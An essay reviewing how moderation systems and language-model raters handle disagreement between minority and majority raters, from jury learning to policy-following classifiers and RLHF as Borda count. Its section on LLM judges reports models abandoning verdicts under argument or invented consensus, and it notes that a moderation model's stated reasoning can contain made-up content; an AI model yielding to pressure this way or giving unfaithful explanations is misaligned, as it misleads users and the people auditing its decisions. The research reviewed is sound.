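By majority vote, the comment is labelled harmless in all three cases. If any one insider could have a comment removed, this one would be removed in the first two cases, although it is probably harmless in the second. The weighted rule labels the coded insult that only insiders recognise as harmful, and the friendly greeting that worries only outsiders as harmless.

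Raters' weights have to depend on their accuracy rather than on whether they belong to the targeted group. If insiders flag 50% of harmful uses of a reclaimed slur and 40% of harmless ones, an insider's flag multiplies the odds that a use is harmful by only 1.25, so insiders lose most of their extra weight. A Kikuyu rater who has never heard the word "Jorabuon" should get no extra weight on posts that contain it, while a Luo speaker should get a lot.

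These rates are difficult to estimate. A project needs some comments whose meaning is already established, or it will judge insiders by how often they agree with outsiders, as the Dawid–Skene method did with rater E. It also has to rely on raters to report their own identity, and extra pay for belonging to a group would tempt some people to lie. Raters from the targeted group also have to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by drawing at most 30% of their comments from those Perspective scored above 0.6, but a site that needs labels for its worst comments can't do the same.

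A 73% chance that a comment is harmful could justify hiding it until a moderator has read it, but would hardly justify permanently banning its writer. If the chance is 15%, the moderator could ask the insider who flagged the comment what the others missed.

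## Can a classifier keep disagreement and still give a decision?

Insiders' flags can only get extra weight if some insiders have read the comment. Most comments on a large site reach no rater, so a classifier has to predict how insiders and everyone else would have judged them. Researchers have built several systems that do this. They call the general approach perspectivism, which means keeping raters' separate judgments instead of merging them before training. In their survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from removing disagreement as noise to predicting it.

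However, the decision whether to remove a comment is still yes or no. For example, 20% of all raters might flag a comment, including 80% of the raters who belong to the group it is about. If that group makes up a tenth of the raters, about 13% of the other raters would flag it. The systems below differ in how much of this pattern they can represent.

### Training on the share of raters

The simplest method is the one that Wulczyn and colleagues tested on Wikipedia comments, which replaces the majority label with the share of raters who flagged the comment. Training adjusts the classifier's score $q$ to reduce a penalty that depends on the label $s$, usually

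$$L = -s\log q - (1-s)\log(1-q).$$

This penalty is smallest when $q = s$. If two raters in ten flag a comment, a majority label of 0 pushes the score as close to zero as possible, while a label of 0.2 pushes it towards 0.2. With the 0.2 label, a score of 0.01 receives a larger penalty than a score of 0.3.

The score now shows how much disagreement to expect, but not where it comes from. Our comment gets about 0.2, and a comment that annoys a scattered fifth of readers gets the same score. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that someone who has to act on such a score usually needs to know who disagrees and why, not just how many people do.

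Keeping disagreement also means keeping mistakes. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025), master's students in data science labeled comments from Wikipedia. The researchers examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. In 46 of them, they found something readers could reasonably see differently, such as whether calling somebody's edits "ridiculous" insults the person. But they considered seven of the 60 to be definite insults or incitement, and four to be definitely not toxic. A label of 0.6, for three votes out of five, describes the 46 ambiguous comments well, but for the 11 clear cases it partly reflects labeling errors.

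### One output per rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept each rater's labels separate. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labeled for hate speech by a pool of 18 raters, with about three raters per post. Their best model has a shared part that turns text into numbers, followed by 18 small outputs, one for each rater. If raters 3, 7 and 12 labeled a post, training on that post adjusts their three outputs and the shared part. The other 15 outputs still benefit because they use the shared part too. For a new post, the model predicts how all 18 raters would label it.

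Majority vote can make labels inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, but one goes to three strict raters and the other to three lenient ones. Majority vote labels the first hateful and the second harmless, so a classifier is trained on a difference that comes from the raters rather than the text. A model trained on individual labels, each linked to its rater, doesn't have this problem.

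The researchers took the majority of the 18 predicted answers and compared it with the actual majority label. The new model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored only 53.5. The new model's gain came from fewer false alarms. Of the posts it labeled as hate speech, 59% had the same majority label, compared with 50% for the ordinary classifier. But it caught 60% of the posts that the majority had labeled as hate speech, while the ordinary classifier caught 69%. A site more concerned about missed harm than over-flagging might prefer the ordinary classifier.

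The method also needs many labels from each rater. The Gab raters had labeled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second dataset, where 82 raters labeled Reddit posts for emotions, the new model did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. Some raters had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so the model had no positive examples for training their outputs. After the researchers dropped the 29 raters with the fewest labels, the new model did better on four of the six, though the margins could be due to chance. Dropping raters was reasonable for a fair comparison, but it conflicts with the method's aim of keeping every rater's view.

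### Predicting the targeted group's answer

A model with one output per rater can work without any information about the raters, so it can't identify which raters belong to the group a comment targets. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues added that step. One program predicts which group a comment targets. A second predicts how offensive a particular rater would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the comment's text and a short description of the rater. The description covers traits such as age, race and education, and the rater's experience of toxic content. The system then looks up the raters who belong to the targeted group and predicts their ratings.

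They trained the second program on Kumar's survey. The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a classifier that ignored who the raters were. It also predicted more accurately how much members of the group would disagree, so it can warn a moderator when a group is split.

The system has to identify the target correctly, or it will rely on the wrong people's views. On 100 comments hand-checked by the researchers, it named exactly the right group or groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. It is also limited to groups that the survey recorded. Kumar's data include how important religion is to each rater but not which religion they follow, so the system can't identify Jewish raters when a comment puts a surname in brackets. It also can't identify deaf raters when the comment is "You speak so well!"

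*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, November 2026) presents a newer version of the idea. Its model has one component for each group of raters and one for each group that a comment might target, and adds their effects together. With 20 groups, this takes 40 components instead of the 400 needed to give every combination its own. The target component shifts the representation before the rater component uses it, so the model can still learn that Black raters are stricter about comments on Black people in particular.

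After training, the site sets a weight $\pi(a,t)$ for each group of raters $a$ judging comments about group $t$. The weights for each target add up to 1, and the model chooses the label $y$ with the largest weighted total

$$\sum_a \pi(a,t)\, f(y \mid x, a, t),$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability that a rater from group $a$ would give comment $x$ that label. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining.

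Gupta and colleagues tested their model with a weight of 1 for the targeted group and 0 for everyone else. When people had marked each comment's target, the model's F1 score averaged 0.65 across groups, compared with 0.55 for a model that, like Fleisig's, adds a description of the rater to the text. When software had to detect the target, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.49. The new model did better in both tests but still missed many toxic comments. Even with the targets marked by hand, it caught 70% of those targeting Black people and only 53% of those targeting Asian people.

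### Jury learning

Jury learning predicts every individual rater and then lets a moderator decide whose predictions count. It works in four steps:

1. **Predict each rater.** Gordon and colleagues also used Kumar's survey. Their model combines the text of a comment with what it has learned about each rater and that rater's groups, much as a film service predicts how a customer will rate a film.
2. **Choose the jury.** The moderator describes who should fill each of 12 seats. A description can be broad, such as "a conservative", or narrow, such as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman".
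3. **Sample juries.** The system draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit the descriptions.
4. **Take the median verdict.** It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and then takes the median of the 100 averages. If the task is a yes-or-no label, each jury votes instead.

Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most of them. The system also reports how many of the 100 juries agreed, and can find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. The makeup can depend on the comment, so women could fill half the seats when the comment is about sexual harassment. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a forum for parents whose moderator reserves eight of the 12 seats for parents.

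On a five-point scale, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 with the ordinary classifier to 0.65 with the model, close to its error for everyone else. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters. This fits the earlier evidence that group membership explains little of the disagreement.

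Gordon and colleagues then recruited 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch. Each saw a sample of comments and designed a jury for an imaginary platform, choosing jurors by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries, which had on average 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's mix of raters. Ten of the 16 moderators prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. Three considered whether a group was likely to agree with other people about which comments were toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors for their verdicts.

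The juries' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments (rounded to 14% in the paper). Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose label changed. The choice of method therefore matters in practice, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. Only the juries used the new model, which predicted panels more accurately even when nobody had chosen the panel members. Some labels would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset. The researchers also didn't test whether the moderators' communities would have preferred the new decisions.

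The predicted jurors never hear a case or talk to each other, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. A real juror who knows what the brackets around a surname mean can explain it to the other 11, but a predicted juror only adds one vote.

### Asking outsiders to guess

All of these systems need some answers from the groups whose judgments they predict, and small groups can be hard to recruit. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could supply part of this information. They collected 120 comments, half of them hostile to women and half to men, and had at least 50 women and 50 men judge each one. Other participants then estimated what percentage of women, or of men, would call the comment toxic. Asking for a percentage, rather than simply whether women would find the comment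 toxic, allows for disagreement within the group.

The estimates were less variable than direct answers but more biased. People tended to guess too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. If everyone costs the same to recruit, it is better to ask members of the group directly. But suppose a member costs ten times as much as an outsider, and the project can afford either one member or ten outsiders. If 80% of women would flag a comment, a single woman's answer puts the figure at 0% or 100%, a typical error of 40 percentage points. Ten men whose guesses average 60% are only 20 points off. Duan and colleagues found that outsiders' estimates were better than direct answers on such tight budgets. The best results on a limited budget came from combining many outsiders' estimates with direct answers from one to three members of the group, which helped correct the bias. With a large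 budget, direct answers were usually better.

Women and men are a favourable case because nearly everybody knows plenty of both. Outsiders who have never heard of a coded insult would presumably all guess far too low. One to three members of the group might reveal the error, if they know the code themselves.

### Sending disputed comments to a person

A classifier can also decline to decide. In the system that Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) describe in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, a comment goes to a human moderator for either of two reasons. The first is that the model is unsure of the label. The system works out a set of possible labels that includes the majority's label at least 90% of the time on average. If the set has to include both "toxic" and "not toxic", a person decides. The second reason is that the model expects raters to disagree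 by more than a threshold that the moderators have set. If $\bar a$ is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, its disagreement score is

$$d = 1 - 2\,|\bar a - 0.5|.$$

The score runs from 0 for a unanimous verdict to 1 for an even split. Our comment, with $\bar a = 0.2$, scores 0.4, the same as if a fifth of every group objected. A site that sends only comments above 0.5 to a moderator would leave it to the classifier, which would probably label it harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 could add a lot of work for moderators. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data that had at least ten raters each, and most of them scored above 0.4. Ordinary comments are less contested, but a large site receives a lot of them.

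A trigger based on groups is better at finding comments like ours. *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests sending a moderator the comments on which the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. The gap between 80% and 20% would easily qualify. But the moderator still has to decide, and if the site picks the moderator at random from people like its raters, there is an 80% chance that the moderator will see no harm either. So the paper's other suggestion, to send comments to people with relevant expertise, matters at least as much as the trigger.

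A trigger based on disagreement fails when the model wrongly predicts that everyone will agree. In the Gab study, the predicted answers usually varied much more when the model got the majority label wrong than when it got it right. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found some errors where the predicted answers were nearly unanimous. A coded insult could easily cause such an error if too few raters had recognised the code for the model to learn it.

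### One comment, four rules

Suppose that a system predicts every rater perfectly. It knows that 80% of the targeted group and 13% of everyone else would flag the comment. A site could turn that knowledge into a decision in at least four ways:

| Rule | Relevant prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a threshold of 50% | 20% of all raters flag the comment | stays up |
| Median juror, with a jury drawn from all raters | the median juror does not flag it | stays up |
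| Worst-off group, with a threshold of 50% | 80% of the targeted group flag it | comes down |
| Per-user filter | each reader's own answer | hidden from 80% of the targeted group and 13% of other people |

Every row uses the same predictions, so the site can't choose a rule by improving its predictions. Changing a rule's details can also reverse its result. With a threshold of 15%, the average rule removes the comment, along with every other comment that 15% of raters dislike. Pachinger and colleagues made a similar choice earlier, when they merged their raters' answers into labels. Their rule gave minority votes for "toxic" more influence, and they report that classifiers can learn from such labels and miss fewer toxic comments.

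A jury's verdict depends on who sits on it. Suppose a jury of 12 calls a comment harmful if at least six members flag it. If the site draws jurors from all raters, only about 2% of juries would flag our comment. If it reserves five seats for the targeted group, 32% would. Reserving a sixth seat raises the share to 54%, so the median jury now calls the comment harmful, even though no rater's opinion has changed.

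The worst-off-group rule, which seems the most protective, needs a list of groups, and a longer list produces more false alarms. Suppose a site consults 20 groups of five raters, and each rater has a one-in-ten chance of flagging an innocent comment. A majority of at least one group will then flag it about 16% of the time. The rule can also work against the people it is supposed to protect. If 60% of outsiders and 20% of insiders would flag a friendly greeting that uses a reclaimed slur, the outsiders count as the worst-off group because more of them object, and the site removes the greeting. Using only the targeted group's answers avoids this result, but it gives insiders the final say, which has its own difficulties.

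### Who sets the weights?

A classifier that keeps disagreement still has to trade missed harm against over-flagging. Its designers make that choice when they set the jury, the weights or the threshold, instead of when they merge the labels. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the field, to which several of them have contributed. They point out that even a model of many people's opinions typically produces a single output, and that researchers often don't say whose opinions should shape it or which disagreements they consider acceptable.

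They also note that most papers in the field still test their models against majority labels, as the Gab study partly did. If 80% of the targeted group would flag a comment but the overall majority wouldn't, such a test counts flagging it as an error. Testing against individual raters, as Gordon and colleagues did, is fairer to minority views, but it measures only how well a model predicts their labels. Xu and Jurgens similarly find that most fairness evaluations describe how a model treats different groups, but not how it should treat them.

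An explicit choice does have the advantage that other people can see it and argue with it. Nobody chose the mix of raters that majority vote turned into a standard, and most users of a classifier never learn what it was. Gordon and colleagues want sites to publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected object, much as lawyers in the United States can object when the other side removes jurors for an improper reason such as race. They also warn that a site could use a jury to avoid taking responsibility, even though the site chose the jurors.

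The same controls can exclude people. A moderator who thinks women complain too much can leave them off the jury, and a site can give any group a weight of zero. Gupta and colleagues warn that people could deliberately use such weights to favour privileged viewpoints. Even well-meant weights can leave out the best judge. Their tests gave all the weight to the targeted group, a setting that would ignore a Luo speaker who knows that "Jorabuon" is a hidden name for the Kikuyu.

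Some decisions allow for options between keeping a comment and removing it. Fleisig and colleagues, in their 2024 critique, suggest looking for outputs that satisfy people who want different things. A site could leave our comment up behind a warning, stop recommending it, or ask the writer to rephrase it. These options are worth using because they reduce the harm from mistakes for both sides, but the site still needs a threshold for each one.

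### Thin data, stereotypes and privacy

The four rules assumed perfect predictions, but real predictions are least accurate in the cases that matter most. Kumar's raters typically labeled only 20 comments each. If one comment in 50 is a coded insult, two-thirds of them never see one, so the model can't learn from their own labels whether they would recognise it. It has to rely on labels from raters who seem similar.

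Predicting a group's judgments from other people's works badly when the group is small. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because the data contained too few of their judgments on comments about the groups in the study. When Gordon and colleagues ran the moderators' juries, they had to drop about 4% of the requested types of juror because the dataset had too few people with those combinations of traits. A small group can therefore be excluded before anyone decides how much weight to give its judgments. In Fleisig's 2023 system, the average error for transgender raters was above 1.24 on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.69 for all raters.

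Borrowing also risks stereotyping. If a model has few answers from Black women over 60, a "Black woman over 60" on a predicted jury may be little more than a guess based on other Black people, other women and other people over 60. The moderator sees a diverse jury, although nobody like that juror may have judged anything similar. Modelling individuals reduces this risk when the data are good, and jury learning shows moderators how widely the members of a group differ. The 2023 paper also warns against using predictions in place of recruiting people. It recommends using predictions to find comments that real members of the group should judge, which seems the safest use given this uncertainty.

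More detail about each rater would improve the predictions but make the raters easier to identify. When Fleisig and colleagues combined the personal details and survey answers of Kumar's raters, fewer than 9% of the profiles fitted more than one person. Anyone who obtained such a dataset and already knew a rater's age, race, education and habits could probably find that person's answers, perhaps including their sexual orientation. A rater's race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem together predicted ratings about as well as the full set of personal details. Asking only for these three facts would reduce the risk, but the system could not then find LGBTQ+ raters when a comment is about LGBTQ+ people. In countries that persecute a group, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

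### A filter for each reader

For readers, a per-user filter avoids much of the conflict, because people who disagree about a comment no longer have to share a decision about it. Kumar's survey offered some support for letting each person have their own threshold, but the 2024 critique argues that personalisation changes the problem without necessarily solving it. The site has to decide when a personal setting is appropriate, since the same technique could also show people misinformation they already believe.

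A filter protects the reader from the comment but leaves the comment in circulation. In our example, 87% of people outside the targeted group would still see it. This is a problem if Waldron is right that hate speech undermines a minority's assurance of equal treatment, because the minority's neighbours are an important part of the audience for such speech. Filtering may even make things worse, because the people most likely to object no longer see the comment and can't answer it. It would also let all racist abuse through to anyone who enjoys it.

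Threats are an even clearer case. If a post gives a family's address and urges people to go there, hiding it only from the family leaves them unwarned while everyone who might go can still see the address. A site also can't personalise a decision to ban a writer, since the writer either has an account or doesn't. Decisions like these need one standard for all users, whether it comes from a predicted jury or a written rule.

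## Do language models used as raters help or hurt minority viewpoints?

A site that wants one standard for all its users no longer needs a crowd to apply it. It can give a written rule to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to follow instructions, and ask whether a comment breaks the rule. This can help minorities a great deal, because a rule can cover a harm that most raters would miss, but only if somebody knows about the harm and writes it down. If the rule doesn't cover a comment, the verdict depends on what the model learned in training, which may include the merged judgments of earlier crowds.

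### Fixed categories and written policies

Some moderation services sort text into categories the provider chose. OpenAI's free service has 13, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Abuse counts as hate if it concerns a listed characteristic, such as race, disability or caste, and as harassment if it concerns anything else, such as playing chess. OpenAI tells customers to use the results to enforce their own policies, but customers can't change what a category covers, only how they respond to it. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested the service on comments from German newspapers, notes that the service does not account for differences between national laws.

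*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation model. The team met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and refined the instructions to leave raters as little room for personal judgment as possible. It then checked raters' labels against in-house auditors' labels, which it treated as correct. This makes labels more consistent, but if a rater recognized a harm that the auditors missed, the check would count the rater's label as an error. Much of the data came from the United States, and only about 5% of it was in languages other than English.

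Other models apply a policy that the customer writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from examples. A site gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy along with a comment or a whole conversation, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The site can change the policy without retraining the model.

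A written policy could fix several failures of crowd labeling. If it explains what brackets around a surname mean, the model can flag them even if no rater would have recognized the code. The site can also give the model the article above the comment "They should all go home", or write an exception for friendly uses of a slur. It could run one policy written by deaf users and another written by its own staff, and record both verdicts. But a policy can only list codes its writers have heard of, and people who use codes tend to change them.

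### How well do models follow a policy?

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to follow whatever policy it is given. The lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model. In their training data, the same comment appears under policies that require opposite labels. For example, one policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another might ban only violent threats against a few. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these examples wrong.

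The table gives F1 scores. GPT-4o is a much larger OpenAI model, and Llama Guard 3 is a model from Meta with fixed categories.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, the team's own test | 91% | 87% | 74% |
| Hate speech, an outside benchmark | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Harassment, the team's own test | 73% | 30% | not reported |

CoPE's lead on hate speech nearly disappeared on the outside benchmark, so the evidence that it follows unusual policies well comes mainly from the team's own tests. A language model also produced most of the answer key for those tests. A GPT-4-based moderation tool labeled each comment under two wordings of the same policy, and people reviewed mainly the comments where the labels differed. If the tool missed a coded insult both times, the answer key probably includes that error.

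The method also needs policies that different readers already apply in nearly the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on the author's intentions or on facts outside the text, but readers often need that information to tell whether a slur is being used in a friendly, reclaimed way. They suggest that the requirement may be useful because it forces policy writers to spell out their criteria. That seems right, but the tests therefore measure how well a model applies a clear rule, and most disputes between insiders and outsiders are about cases that have no clear rule yet.

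Giving a model several policies at once is harder than giving it one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the model labels a text correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for a tool OpenAI uses internally. The test is strict, since a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get only about 47% of texts entirely right if its errors were independent. Still, a site that ran several communities' policies in a single request could expect many texts to get at least one wrong verdict.

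OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so human raters aren't redundant. The model's reasoning also doesn't always explain its verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents the reasoning as a way to audit decisions, but the technical report warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy.

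### Do verdicts survive an argument?

Fatigue may lead a human rater to judge the same comment differently in the evening than in the morning, but it doesn't affect models. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges of safety, toxicity and other matters. Repeating a question, adding irrelevant characters or reordering the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

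The researchers then argued with the models, in conversations of up to ten turns. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed on difficult texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minorities:

| Type of pressure | Yes-or-no verdicts | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 19% | 10% |
| A counterargument | 14% | 12% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 17% | 10% |
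| An invented consensus against the verdict | 25% | 19% |
| Another model that adapted its arguments | 69% | 62% |

In the five datasets with reference labels, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the reference label, as did 70% of those under adaptive pressure. *Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophancy, a tendency to give way to whoever is arguing, outweighs honest reassessment. That may be too harsh, because if a model starts out right on 65% of yes-or-no questions and then changes verdicts at random, 65% of the changes will be for the worse. The figures show that arguing with these models doesn't reliably improve their verdicts, but not that bad arguments work better than good ones.

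Most sites never argue with a model about its verdicts, so these results matter mainly if a site lets users appeal to one. A Jewish user could use an appeal to explain the brackets, but a persistent harasser could also use one to convince the model that they are harmless. The effect of an invented consensus is particularly worrying for minorities, because an outvoted rater faces a real one, and a model that yields to consensus can't be relied on to defend that rater's view. The researchers didn't test people in the same way, and people also give in to majorities.

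### Simulated members of a group

A project that can't recruit deaf raters could tell a language model to answer as a 60-year-old deaf woman. This costs little, and no deaf person has to read abuse. But the model's answers may be based only on what its training text contains about such people, much of it probably written by others, whereas jury learning predicts jurors' answers from those of real raters.

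Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that simulated perspectives often replace real voices with "model-derived caricatures of diversity". They also report that automated judges tend to side with managers and decision-makers over the people affected. In an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic details barely helped a model trained on real ratings predict the answers of new raters, so a model without such training seems unlikely to do better from a one-line description of the rater.

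Simulation can also hide disagreement within a group. Suppose 60% of gay men would accept a certain use of a reclaimed slur and 40% would report it. If the model always gives its most probable answer, a hundred simulated gay men will all accept it. Adding randomness makes the answers vary, but the split then reflects the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, which may not be close to 60 to 40. The only way to check the split is to survey real gay men.

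A hundred raters simulated by one model also lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. If the model doesn't connect the brackets with antisemitism, all hundred will miss the insult.

### When people check the machine's labels

Many projects now have a model label the texts first and ask people to correct the labels. In principle, a rater who notices a coded insult that the model missed can still change the label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested whether people make such corrections in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They asked 410 crowd workers to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and others didn't.

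When workers couldn't see the labels that GPT-4 suggested for the New York excerpts, a majority of five chose 40% of those labels. When they could see them, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five workers chose 8% of the suggested labels when they couldn't see them and up to 38% when they could. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. With suggestions, workers were no faster but felt more confident.

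Some of this may be an improvement, since the task had 20 possible labels and a suggestion may have pointed out a theme that workers would otherwise have overlooked. But the suggestions also changed how common some reasons appeared to be. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal reason for vaccine decisions in the unassisted labels, with 4 excerpts, but tied for second place with 19 excerpts once workers saw the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its answers.

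The experiment didn't involve harmful speech, and raters might resist a suggestion more when a comment insults them. But most people who rate a coded insult aren't its targets, and seeing a "harmless" label already on the screen gives them even less reason to look again. Researchers could then mistake the higher agreement for higher quality. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing raters alternative answers or the model's confidence. A project could also collect each rater's own judgment before revealing the model's, at least for a sample of comments.

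### How Perspective's mistakes counted as success

Replacing the crowd with a model doesn't get rid of the crowd's old labels. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter the text from which language models learn, and 61 that used it to grade what the models wrote. They describe a loop:

1. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label texts as toxic or to decide which texts to remove.
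2. They trained models on the resulting data.
3. They graded the models with Perspective, or with benchmarks that Perspective had labeled.

Suppose that Perspective wrongly flags half of all friendly remarks in African American English. Filtering training text with Perspective then removes many such remarks, so the model rarely learns to write them. Suppose also that two models never write anything toxic, but one uses the dialect in a tenth of its replies and the other never does. Perspective gives the first a toxicity rate of 5% and the second a rate of zero, so the model that has lost the dialect looks safer.

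Hartmann and colleagues base their account on the published literature and don't measure how much the loop changed any particular model. Experiments by Xu and colleagues support part of that account, since training GPT-2 against toxicity labels made it worse at African American English. Perspective's scores were also unstable. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings, cut the number of "toxic" prompts by 49%, and rescoring another benchmark changed the ranking of 37 language models.

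Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after its service ends. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Markov and colleagues included half of one Jigsaw training set in the training data for OpenAI's classifier and compared the classifier with Perspective. An early version labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful, much as Perspective had done with "I am a gay man", although Jigsaw's data may not have been the cause. Adding 69,000 artificial examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it. OpenAI's 2026 document still refers developers to the 2022 paper for details of the training data and doesn't list the datasets behind the current version, so outsiders can't tell whether Jigsaw's raters still influence its decisions.

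### The vote inside chatbot training

Crowds also shape language models through preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model then learns a score $u$ for each reply, usually by assuming that raters prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

Further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. This is also a form of aggregation, even though nobody counts votes, because each reply gets a single score.

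Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule it amounts to. They call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They proved that with hidden context the scores rank replies by Borda count, a method named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A reply's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to another reply:

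$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about deaf people. The chatbot could tell a joke that mocks how deaf people speak, tell a gentler joke, or refuse. Six out of ten raters rank the replies in that order, from best to worst. The other four rank the gentler joke first, the refusal second, and the mocking joke last.

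| Reply | Preferred to mocking joke | Preferred to gentler joke | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentler joke | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

(The averages exclude each reply's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.) The gentler joke wins, although a majority prefers the mocking one to either alternative. Borda count favors replies that few people rank last, so it protects the minority better here than majority rule would.

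That protection is fragile. Without the refusal among the replies, the mocking joke would have won 60% to 40%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly shows that the outcome depends on which comparisons a team happened to collect. Raters can also gain by lying. If the six raters pretended to like the gentler joke least, its average would fall to 40% and the mocking joke would win.

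Borda count also ignores how much people care. Suppose the only options are the two jokes, and nine raters in ten slightly prefer the mocking one while the tenth finds it degrading. If its benefit to each of the nine is 1 and its harm to the tenth is 20, the average effect is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$, so it does more harm than good. But the mocking joke wins easily because the data include only which joke each rater prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot that learns not to mention grants for poor students because most of its users are rich. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A bigot may feel as strongly as a target, though, and they don't simply recommend giving strong feelings more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

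*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the Borda result as established, but the result has exceptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that preference training respects pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, in which case the mocking joke would win the three-way contest. Chatbots also choose from a vast number of possible replies, while voters choose from a short list of candidates, a mismatch that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that other training objectives correspond to other voting rules, so developers who chose the usual objective also chose a voting rule, even if most of them weren't thinking about voting.

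### Training for several sets of values

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train models that represent several value systems instead of one blend. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a step toward this by training a reward model to learn a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied conflicting standards.

The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model wasn't told which standard they had used. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their score range, so that a reply needed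 a decent score even by the least favorable standard. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious ranking, the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts, so the improvement came from the ranking method and not from learning a range of scores.

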